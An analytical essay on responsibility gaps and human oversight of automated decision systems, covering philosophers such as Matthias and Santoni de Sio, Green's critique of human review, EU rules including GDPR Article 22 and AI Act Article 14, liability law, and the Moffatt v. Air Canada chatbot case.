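The central disagreement is about whether people must be able to foresee the particular harm to be at fault, or only its kind. Requiring them to foresee the particular harm excuses too many people, including the drunk driver, who can't know whom he will hit. But foreseeing that something may go wrong can't be enough either, because that is true of every machine. A useful description of the risk is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, if a hospital can foresee that its tool may stop treating a symptom as urgent after an unusual run of patients, it has a reason to check the tool during outbreaks.

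Matthias gives the example of an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its walking style, discovers that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The parents could hardly have expected their toy to start galloping. But even without predicting the gallop, a company that lets a toy change how it moves can foresee that it might move faster and hit someone, and can limit its speed.

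Responsibility also doesn't require the guarantee that Matthias found missing from statistical predictions, since nobody demands one from surgeons or bridge builders. His argument is stronger where even the kind of harm is unforeseeable. The handbook chapter, which otherwise argues against him, accepts that there may be a responsibility gap in such cases. They should be rare for a tool with one narrow job. A triage tool, for example, can do little harm except by putting patients in the wrong order. They are more likely with a system that can take many kinds of action. Even then, the excuse ends once one hospital has reported the new kind of failure, because other hospitals can be expected to guard against it.

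### Being responsible and holding people responsible

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because it repeats an older one. Philosophers used to assume that people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control, and that it is right to hold them responsible because they are responsible. In 1962 P. F. Strawson argued the reverse, that people are responsible because of our practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

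Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by whether they start from people's capacities or from social practices. Sparrow and Heather Roff start from capacities, look for someone with enough control to be responsible, and find nobody. Himmelreich, John Danaher and Steven Kraaijeveld also start from capacities but don't think AI leaves a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from social practices, which can adapt to new technology, and see no gap either. Oimann and Tollon found no one who starts from practices and believes in the gap.

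This helps to explain why some of these authors don't address one another's arguments, but it doesn't settle who is right. A society could start blaming hospital boards for everything their learning tools do, but that practice could be mistaken. Toddlers wouldn't become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Strawson's followers usually answer that blame must also be fitting. But to decide whether blaming the careful hospital is fitting, we would have to ask what its staff knew and could have done, which again raises the question of what they could have foreseen.

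### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Another reply is that someone could volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous robots do. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating, since the general who accepts responsibility may have done nothing wrong.

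They are right that nobody can become blameworthy by signing something. But the general can promise to explain what happened, accept judgement on it and resign if necessary, as a minister answers for a department's mistakes. This makes her accountable without treating her as at fault. The arrangement is fair only if she agrees freely and has the authority to find out what went wrong.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would instead make users responsible. They argue that people may act freely in society only if they respect the same freedom in others and can face blame when they don't. A machine can't meet this condition, so it can act only under its user's right, and the user is therefore responsible before the machine does anything. They think this would also encourage companies to make safer machines. Their approach gives victims a clear person to turn to, but someone who buys a driverless car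 knows much less about it than the manufacturer and can change almost nothing about how it drives.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that philosophers have concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which can occur separately.

| Gap | Example | What would help to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody fairly deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Giving people in the chain the knowledge, skill and motivation to prevent harm |
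| Moral accountability: people can't explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Making sure that doctors understand the system and their own part in the decision |
| Public accountability: officials can't explain a decision to the public | A contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits | Keeping officials able and willing to explain decisions, rather than leaving this to contractors |
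| Active responsibility: people don't see preventing harm as their job, or can't do it | A manager thinks only about her product's benefits | Training, incentives and a safety culture like the one in aviation |

Of the four responsibility gaps, only the culpability gap corresponds to Matthias's problem, and none requires a machine that learns. Large organisations already create gaps through the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Robodebt used a simple formula, and many recipients still had no proper explanation of their debts.

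Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are also wary of quick solutions. Software that explains its outputs can help, but the explanation may come only after the harm, and only a few experts may understand it. Blame doesn't always require an explanation either, since a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be at fault even if nobody can explain why it killed civilians. New compensation laws would get victims paid, but wouldn't by themselves make anyone explain a decision or take more care.

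### Meaningful human control

Their own remedy is *meaningful human control*, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It has two conditions and applies to the people and rules around a machine as well as to the machine.

*Tracking* requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. Triage exists so that the sickest patients are seen first. A tool at Rosa's hospital that prioritized shorter average waits over urgent cases would fail this condition even if it worked exactly as programmed.

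*Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can and can't do. That person must also know that others may rightly blame them for its behaviour, and be able to meet the demands of that role. At Rosa's hospital, this could be a doctor who understands the nightly updates and has the authority to reverse them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this approach to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car that Uber was testing in automated mode killed a pedestrian while a human operator was on board. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been in a position to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the charge relied on too narrow an idea of control. Uber had chosen to test features that weren't yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract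 technology companies. Both decisions influenced what the car did, so both organisations seem to deserve some blame and owe the public an explanation. Under the tracing condition, it also matters whether the operator had the training and attention that her job required. A gap can arise when the managers who have the technical ability to prevent a crash aren't motivated to do so, and the drivers who are motivated lack the skill.

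Meaningful human control is mainly a way to prevent responsibility gaps before a system goes into service. If a company ignores it, the conditions for such control may show what the company failed to do, but they can't give people knowledge they lacked at the time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also accept that some systems may never meet these conditions, including learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer reflect the reasons of the people responsible for them. If control is essential, the only option is not to use those systems, which Matthias thought unrealistic.

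### Gaps worth having

Most of these authors assume that a responsibility gap would be bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. Whatever she does, she fails someone she had a duty to, and she may feel guilty for years. She could persuade herself there was no real conflict, accept the choice and its burden, or pass the choice to someone else. Passing it to another person only moves the distress, as happens when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but people get the full benefit only if nobody blames them for what the machine chose.

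Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral judgements. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that if hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they should not escape responsibility by having a machine divide it. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the choice is painful, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. He adds that if the choice really was tragic, it was often unfair to blame anyone for it in the first place.

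If so, it would also be unfair to blame a doctor who made the choice herself, and we could stop blaming her without using a machine. The machine mainly relieves people of a painful decision. That has some value, but organisations could easily abuse it by describing ordinary decisions as tragic. Danaher recognises this danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice. He also suggests that social insurance could compensate people for serious unexpected harm.

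He suggests, less convincingly, that we might sometimes prefer an opaque system for tragic choices because spelling out the trade-offs can make them harder to bear. A hospital can spare its doctors blame for a tragic choice and still tell the patient's family how they made it. If the hospital used a deliberately opaque system, it would have no explanation to give.

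## The case for human review of decisions and the case against relying on it

A person who checks a machine's decision might catch a mistake in time, and might be able to give the affected family an explanation that the machine can't. Lawmakers in many countries therefore want people to review automated decisions about matters such as benefits, loans and prison sentences. Critics reply that reviewers usually can't do what lawmakers hope, and that appointing them makes it easier to put bad systems into use.

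### What a good reviewer can do

Given half an hour instead of a minute, Anna's caseworker could have called her and compared her payslips with the bakery's filings. The software couldn't, because it had only two sets of figures and one of them was wrong.

A case from Michigan suggests how much human review can matter. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that the state's unemployment agency used to find fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check and, if nobody answered, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the review, since this wasn't an experiment. The reviewers also weren't much of a safeguard,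 because they let through so many false accusations. Still, after a class-action lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

A reviewer can also help when the system has made no mistake. A program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is reasonable for most patients. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, a doctor who knows that can correct the estimate. The developer could add a question about transfusions, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

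People can also make exceptions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a tension between two things judges, teachers and social workers have to do: apply the same rules to everyone and respond to each person's circumstances. Software is good at applying rules consistently, but if a claimant misses a deadline because her son is in hospital, a caseworker can see that the rule wasn't meant for cases like hers.

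Another argument for human review is that people need reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal them. Someone who loses a job or is refused parole needs to know why before deciding whether to contest it, and at a hearing they can bring up something that nobody thought to ask about. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the data had been gathered mattered far more to them. However, a reviewer who doesn't know how the machine reached its result may make up a reason afterwards, which could make a bad decision look more legitimate than it is.

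Some people think that having a human make decisions matters for its own sake. In the strong version of this view, a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces them to their data, while a human shows them respect just by being human. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a weaker version may be easier to accept, in which the reviewer shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening to the person's side. The weaker version is more convincing, because the strong one implies that Anna received some respect from a caseworker who never opened her file.

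### Nine reasons to involve a person

Under these arguments, a reviewer has several different jobs. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons policymakers might put a person in the loop, not all of them admirable.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances or counteract bias | An officer checks a face-recognition match, knowing that such systems have been less accurate for Black women than for white men |
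| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | An official explains why the board refused parole |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge, rather than a program, passes sentence |
| Accountability | Make sure that someone is liable or can be blamed | A doctor makes the final decision after reading the software's advice |
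| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A manager signs off every batch of decisions |
| Friction | Slow things down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Protect jobs | A driver stays in a truck that can drive itself |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's figures |

Only some of these roles are meant mainly to improve accuracy, and a regulator might accept less accurate decisions for the sake of another role. The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons only has to understand it, and someone who is there to take the blame needs no power at all.

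It is therefore hard to judge whether a reviewer has succeeded until someone has stated the reviewer's purpose. Crootof and colleagues think legislators should state it or require a system's designers to do so. Otherwise, a profession can defend its jobs by talking about safety without anyone asking whether a better machine would be safer still. Crootof and colleagues suspect many reviewers today are only stand-ins.

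They also warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding the machine changes the person's job. A caseworker who used to investigate claims now spends the day looking for occasional errors in the machine's output, which is duller work and requires a different skill.

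### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but people can then usually demand that a human intervene. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of this later review.

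The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid the rule, since a bank could let software score its customers and have a clerk click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret the article in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), involved SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to keep up their payments and passes the result to lenders. If calculating a score wasn't a decision, SCHUFA had only supplied a number, and the lender could say that its own staff had made the decision.

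The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 itself, rather than leaving this to the lender. This makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a clerk to sign off at the end. Anna could try a similar argument because the red label practically decided her case, though a court would have to decide whether the ruling extends to software that an agency runs for itself. The ruling doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers who look at the file can tell a good score from a bad one.

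The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to drop this change.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

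They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, although laws rarely warn people about a particular psychological tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on developers without properly addressing design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, the developer of Anna's software could put a warning on every screen, but the benefits office would still give caseworkers one minute per claim. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* makes a similar complaint about UK and EU law, arguing that reviewers often can't prevent the failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements and shouldn't be made scapegoats for them.

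Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so a second check would be especially valuable there.

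None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

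Systems already in use before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that installed software like Anna's in the autumn of 2027 and did not change it would therefore have almost three years before Article 14 applied to it.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green found three approaches to human oversight in 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend it for software used by governments. The documents include laws, bills, official guidance and material about controversial risk scores used in criminal justice and child welfare in the United States.

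Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Kenya and Argentina prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil allows them but gives people protections. Twelve of these policies let people ask for a human to review the decision afterwards.

Another fourteen policies emphasise human discretion. In Canada, for example, a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses software for high-impact decisions. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect, stresses that its supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to follow up.

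The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. They include a Washington State law covering important government decisions made with facial recognition. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three ideas in them: reviewers should have the authority to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information rather than depending on its output.

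### Why Green thinks reviewers can't do the job

Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. Restricting "solely" automated decisions has little effect on the most controversial government systems, because people already make the final decision in courts and child welfare agencies. Where no person is involved, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone to click a button, though the SCHUFA ruling, which came after his article, has made that harder in the EU. A right to human review afterwards puts the burden of challenging a decision on the person it has already harmed, and many people don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. Even a successful appeal would have come too late for Anna to pay her rent on time.

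Giving reviewers discretion helps if they use it well, but Green cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice from machines and others in which they rejected good advice. He also reports that when judges depart from risk scores, they often do so in harsher and racially biased ways.

He thinks the demand for meaningful review fails for similar reasons. Most judges already have the authority to disagree with the software. In some studies, explanations meant to help reviewers understand the system made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Reviewers are also supposed to consider everything relevant, but people tend to give more weight to whatever the software highlights, often without realising it. A judge who sees a risk score may think more about risk and less about other things that should affect a sentence.

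Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if you can't see how it was made. Review can still work, since a caseworker may have information that the software lacks. Green also cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their software's errors. His evidence better supports the claim that agencies can't take good review for granted than the claim that it never happens.

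### How review can protect a bad system

Green's other main objection is political. If reviewers don't prevent harm but everyone believes they do, their presence makes people worry less about systems they should worry about. Leaders can also take credit for a system when it works and blame the staff who operate it when it doesn't. Green argues that this happened after Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a facial recognition match.

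Austria's employment service justified its software for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but when people criticised the software, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Human review offered similar reassurance in Robodebt, where officials who knew about the risk of false debts expected reviews and appeals to deal with it.

These examples show that officials use review to defend their systems, but not how often an agency would have dropped a system without that defence. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt even though it had removed most of the human checks. Still, the accountability part of the objection doesn't depend on what agencies would otherwise do, because leaders should answer for their own choices whether or not a caseworker approved a decision.

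Green adds that even perfect reviewers would leave some problems unsolved. Suppose a city uses facial recognition to follow people who attend protests. Reviewers who corrected every false match would make the surveillance more accurate and easier for the city to defend. If the objection is to the surveillance itself, someone needs the power to stop it, and reviewers of individual matches don't have that power.

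### Wisconsin v. Loomis

Green examines one court's reliance on human review. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to be arrested again within two years. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that such scores could be wrong or biased, and that letting a program determine a sentence might violate due process, the right to a fair legal procedure. It allowed judges to use COMPAS anyway, because they would still decide the sentence themselves.

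To deal with errors and bias, the court required a list of concerns about COMPAS to accompany the scores. Green thinks this gives judges contradictory guidance, since the court praised the scores as reliable but also warned that they might be badly flawed. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of some groups still doesn't know whether it has overstated the risk of the defendant in front of her. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the scores, it should have kept them out of courtrooms until they improved.

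To protect due process, the court ruled that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score. Green sees a contradiction in this. A score can improve sentencing, as the court hoped, only if it changes some sentences, and those sentences can't be defended by saying that the score made no difference.

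The court could reply that a score can inform a decision without settling it. A judge might consider it along with the crime and the defendant's record, as she would a probation officer's opinion. This position is coherent, and Green's argument doesn't refute it. But in a borderline case the score could still be the reason someone goes to prison. And if people often don't notice how much a number has influenced them, a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weak evidence.

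### Repairing the system instead of overriding it

Organisations that build or use risk scores often cite overrides as proof that people are still in charge. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score, encouraged staff to override its scores when their professional judgement differed from them. Some official guidance warns that if reviewers agree with a system too often, the decisions are effectively automated.

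Green, by contrast, argues that if an agency doesn't trust a system to decide without frequent overrides, the system either predicts badly or ignores something important. Green says the agency should then repair the system, or stop using it if it can't be repaired.

This argument is persuasive when the same error keeps coming back. If Anna's software often flags people whose employers file wages late, the agency could rely on caseworkers to overrule it every time, but correcting the rule once would also protect claimants whose caseworker is in a hurry. The argument is weaker when the exceptions are rare and all different, like the patient who refuses transfusions. A system that needs overriding in two cases out of a hundred may be worth keeping if reviewers can find those two, because staff working without it will also make mistakes.

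### Oversight by institutions

Green proposes a two-stage process of institutional oversight that would require agencies to justify a system before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want to simply remove human reviewers and leave decisions to automated systems.

In the first, the agency writes a report explaining why the system is appropriate. He would put some uses off limits however accurate the system is, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and outsiders can examine its code and data. The standard should be higher when an error would have more serious consequences.

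| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide, with help from software only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | Software decides mostly or entirely by itself | People decide, with help from software only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it also needs evidence that this particular combination works, which testing the software alone doesn't provide. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often for one racial group than another.

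In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something like this for surveillance technology. City departments must report how they would use it and what effects it would have, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and must respond to them.

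In the first stage, Anna's agency might have given caseworkers a hundred old claims, some with late wage filings, and counted how many false flags they caught with a minute for each claim. If they had caught few, the agency would have known this before it suspended anyone. The head of the agency would also have signed a public report, so people would know whom to question afterwards.

The approach depends on the reports being honest. Robodebt also had a form of institutional approval, but officials had removed the reference to averaging from the proposal sent to ministers. Publishing the proposal would have let lawyers and welfare groups ask how the department planned to calculate the debts, which is a good argument for the second stage. But few people have time to read such reports, and Green accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to get strong public participation in these decisions.

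### Letting the machine decide alone

A third view is that a machine should decide alone where it does better without a reviewer. In the article "Robophobia", the law professor Andrew Keane Woods argued that people are biased against decisions by machines, and that one remedy is to keep biased people out of the loop. In EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022), a commentary, a lawyer who had long promoted combining people and AI resisted excluding humans by default, but admitted that this might be his own prejudice.

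Human reviewers can introduce more errors than they fix, which supports the case for full automation. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which fixes 30 decisions, but she also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 errors. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 58.

In general, if the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

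*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

To improve on the software in this example, the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and she is only 15 times as likely. She would have to be even more selective if the software were more accurate. If it made only 10 errors in 1,000, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly suspending Anna does much more harm than paying a fraudster for another month, a reviewer who mostly rescues honest claimants could be worthwhile even if she makes more mistakes overall. The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which decisions are correct. That is reasonable when predicting which sewer will need maintenance, but much less so when setting a prison sentence, because predicting who will be arrested again is only part of deciding what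 someone deserves.

Green accepts full automation when a decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, and notes that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Crootof and colleagues take no common position, partly because they disagree. Price has argued that medical AI will do a lot of good and that doctors often won't improve on it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes.

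Even without a reviewer, someone would have to keep checking that the machine was better than people. A machine that outperforms people this year may do worse after employers change how they report wages, and an agency that no longer looks at individual claims might be slow to notice.

### What review is worth if it doesn't improve accuracy

Defenders of human review can concede that it doesn't reduce errors and still support it. Someone who has lost her benefits may want a person to listen to her, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Of two systems that make the same number of mistakes, the one that offers this is better.

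The reply is most convincing for appeals. Much of Green's evidence concerns people who look at a machine's output along with the information in front of them, whereas a claimant can bring something new to an appeal, such as payslips. His point that many people never appeal is a reason to make appeals easier and to keep paying benefits until an appeal is settled, rather than to abolish appeals.

The argument from dignity is weaker for routine review. A caseworker who has a minute per claim doesn't listen to the claimants, so her review adds little dignity, whatever its effect on accuracy. And if reviewers make decisions worse, some people will wrongly lose their benefits so that others can have a human decision. It isn't obvious that the people who lose out would agree to this.

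Defenders can also object that Green's evidence is old, since he published in 2022 and many of his studies tested risk scores or earlier kinds of automation. AI has improved greatly since then, but it isn't clear whether this strengthens or weakens his argument. Newer systems might help reviewers check cases by answering questions about them. But a system that is rarely wrong gives reviewers less practice at finding errors, and its justifications for wrong answers can be more persuasive.

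Green himself calls the scope for better oversight an open empirical question. His proposal doesn't depend on the answer, since an agency would have to test its own reviewers with the system it planned to use. If they were good at catching the system's mistakes, the agency could keep them and publish the results.

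## How the law assigns responsibility for harms no one foresaw

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be at fault for a harm when they could foresee only its general kind. Courts have ruled on much the same question for generations, mostly in cases that didn't involve computers, and they sometimes make people pay for a harm without proof that they foresaw it. A society can function with such rulings, although that doesn't show they are fair.

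### Three ways to claim

Omar takes a heart drug whose safe dose depends on how well his kidneys work. His pharmacy chain uses software that recommends doses and learns from pharmacists' corrections. During a strike at the local laboratory, many kidney results are missing, and busy pharmacists approve prescriptions without them. The software learns to treat a missing result as a normal one. It recommends twice the safe dose for Omar. Leila, the pharmacist, approves it, and he spends nine days in hospital. Before selling the software, the developer had tested it on missing results, and it always requested a new kidney test. Nobody expected it to stop doing so.

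Omar could first sue for **negligence**. He would have to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Two cases show what "kind" means. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning a boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The wharf's owners lost because the court accepted that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water.

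Negligence law doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular accident. Omar could argue that a developer whose software keeps learning should expect it to unlearn things, and should repeat its safety tests after every update. If the developer had repeated the tests, and the strike produced a situation that no sensible test would have included, Omar would probably lose.

His second route is **strict product liability**, which requires him to prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. A dosing program that assumes healthy kidneys when it has no kidney test result is less safe than patients are entitled to expect, and the developer's thorough testing is not a defense. Foreseeability can still matter, because many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. American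 courts also disagree about whether software by itself is a product.

The third route is an **employer's liability** for its staff, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Omar would have to prove that Leila committed a wrong, usually negligence, while doing her job. The chain would then have to pay even if its managers had trained and supervised her perfectly. If her screen showed that the kidney result was missing, she was probably careless. If it showed "kidney function: normal", she probably wasn't, so Omar's claim by this route would probably fail.

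| Route | Whom Omar would sue | What he must prove | Does foresight matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer, chain or Leila | Duty, lack of reasonable care, cause, injury | Yes, of the kind of harm |
| Strict product liability | Developer | Defect, cause, injury | Not in principle, though some courts and defences bring it back |
| Employer's liability | Chain | A wrong by Leila in the course of her work | Not by the employer, but usually by the employee |

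A court could put the software in Leila's place and hold the chain liable for it as it would for a clerk. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explores something like this, applying to AI agents the analysis that lawyers and economists use when one person acts on another's behalf. But an employer usually pays only when an employee has done something legally wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. To extend the rule, a court would have to decide what counts as a careless program. It could compare the software with a careful pharmacist or with rival software, and the choice might decide Omar's case.

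### The European Union's new product rules

The EU has rewritten its strict liability law to account for software. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

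A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, how well it resists hacking, and how its ability to keep learning may affect its safety. Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a product was sound when they sold it. That defence no longer works if the fault came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. If Omar's developer still controlled how the software learned, it couldn't defend itself by showing that the software passed its tests before the sale.

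The directive also helps people who can't see inside the product. If Omar presents enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court will presume a defect if:

- the developer doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could come to include the AI Act's Article 14 on human oversight
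- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, Omar only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer is exempt from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence. The exemption is a legal version of Matthias's gap, but much narrower, because it depends on what anyone could have known rather than what the manufacturer knew. Omar's developer would struggle to qualify, because researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks can lose old skills while learning new ones.

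The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a lost benefit payment or a rejected job application, so it would do little for someone like Anna. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped her. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. People with purely financial losses therefore still depend on national law, under which they may have to prove every step of their case themselves.

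### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has taken a different approach by ruling out one defence. Its general rule, as the California Legislature summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has also barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls AB 316 "a simple but powerful guardrail".

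The ban is simple, but less powerful than it sounds. The full section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In Omar's case, the developer's lawyer couldn't tell a California jury that the company isn't liable because the software changed by itself. She could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the change, or that Leila was mostly to blame. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because it rules out only that one argument and leaves juries to decide what people should have foreseen.

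### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada had tried a similar excuse. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled, but the same answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

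In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for inaccurate information its chatbot gave a customer. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

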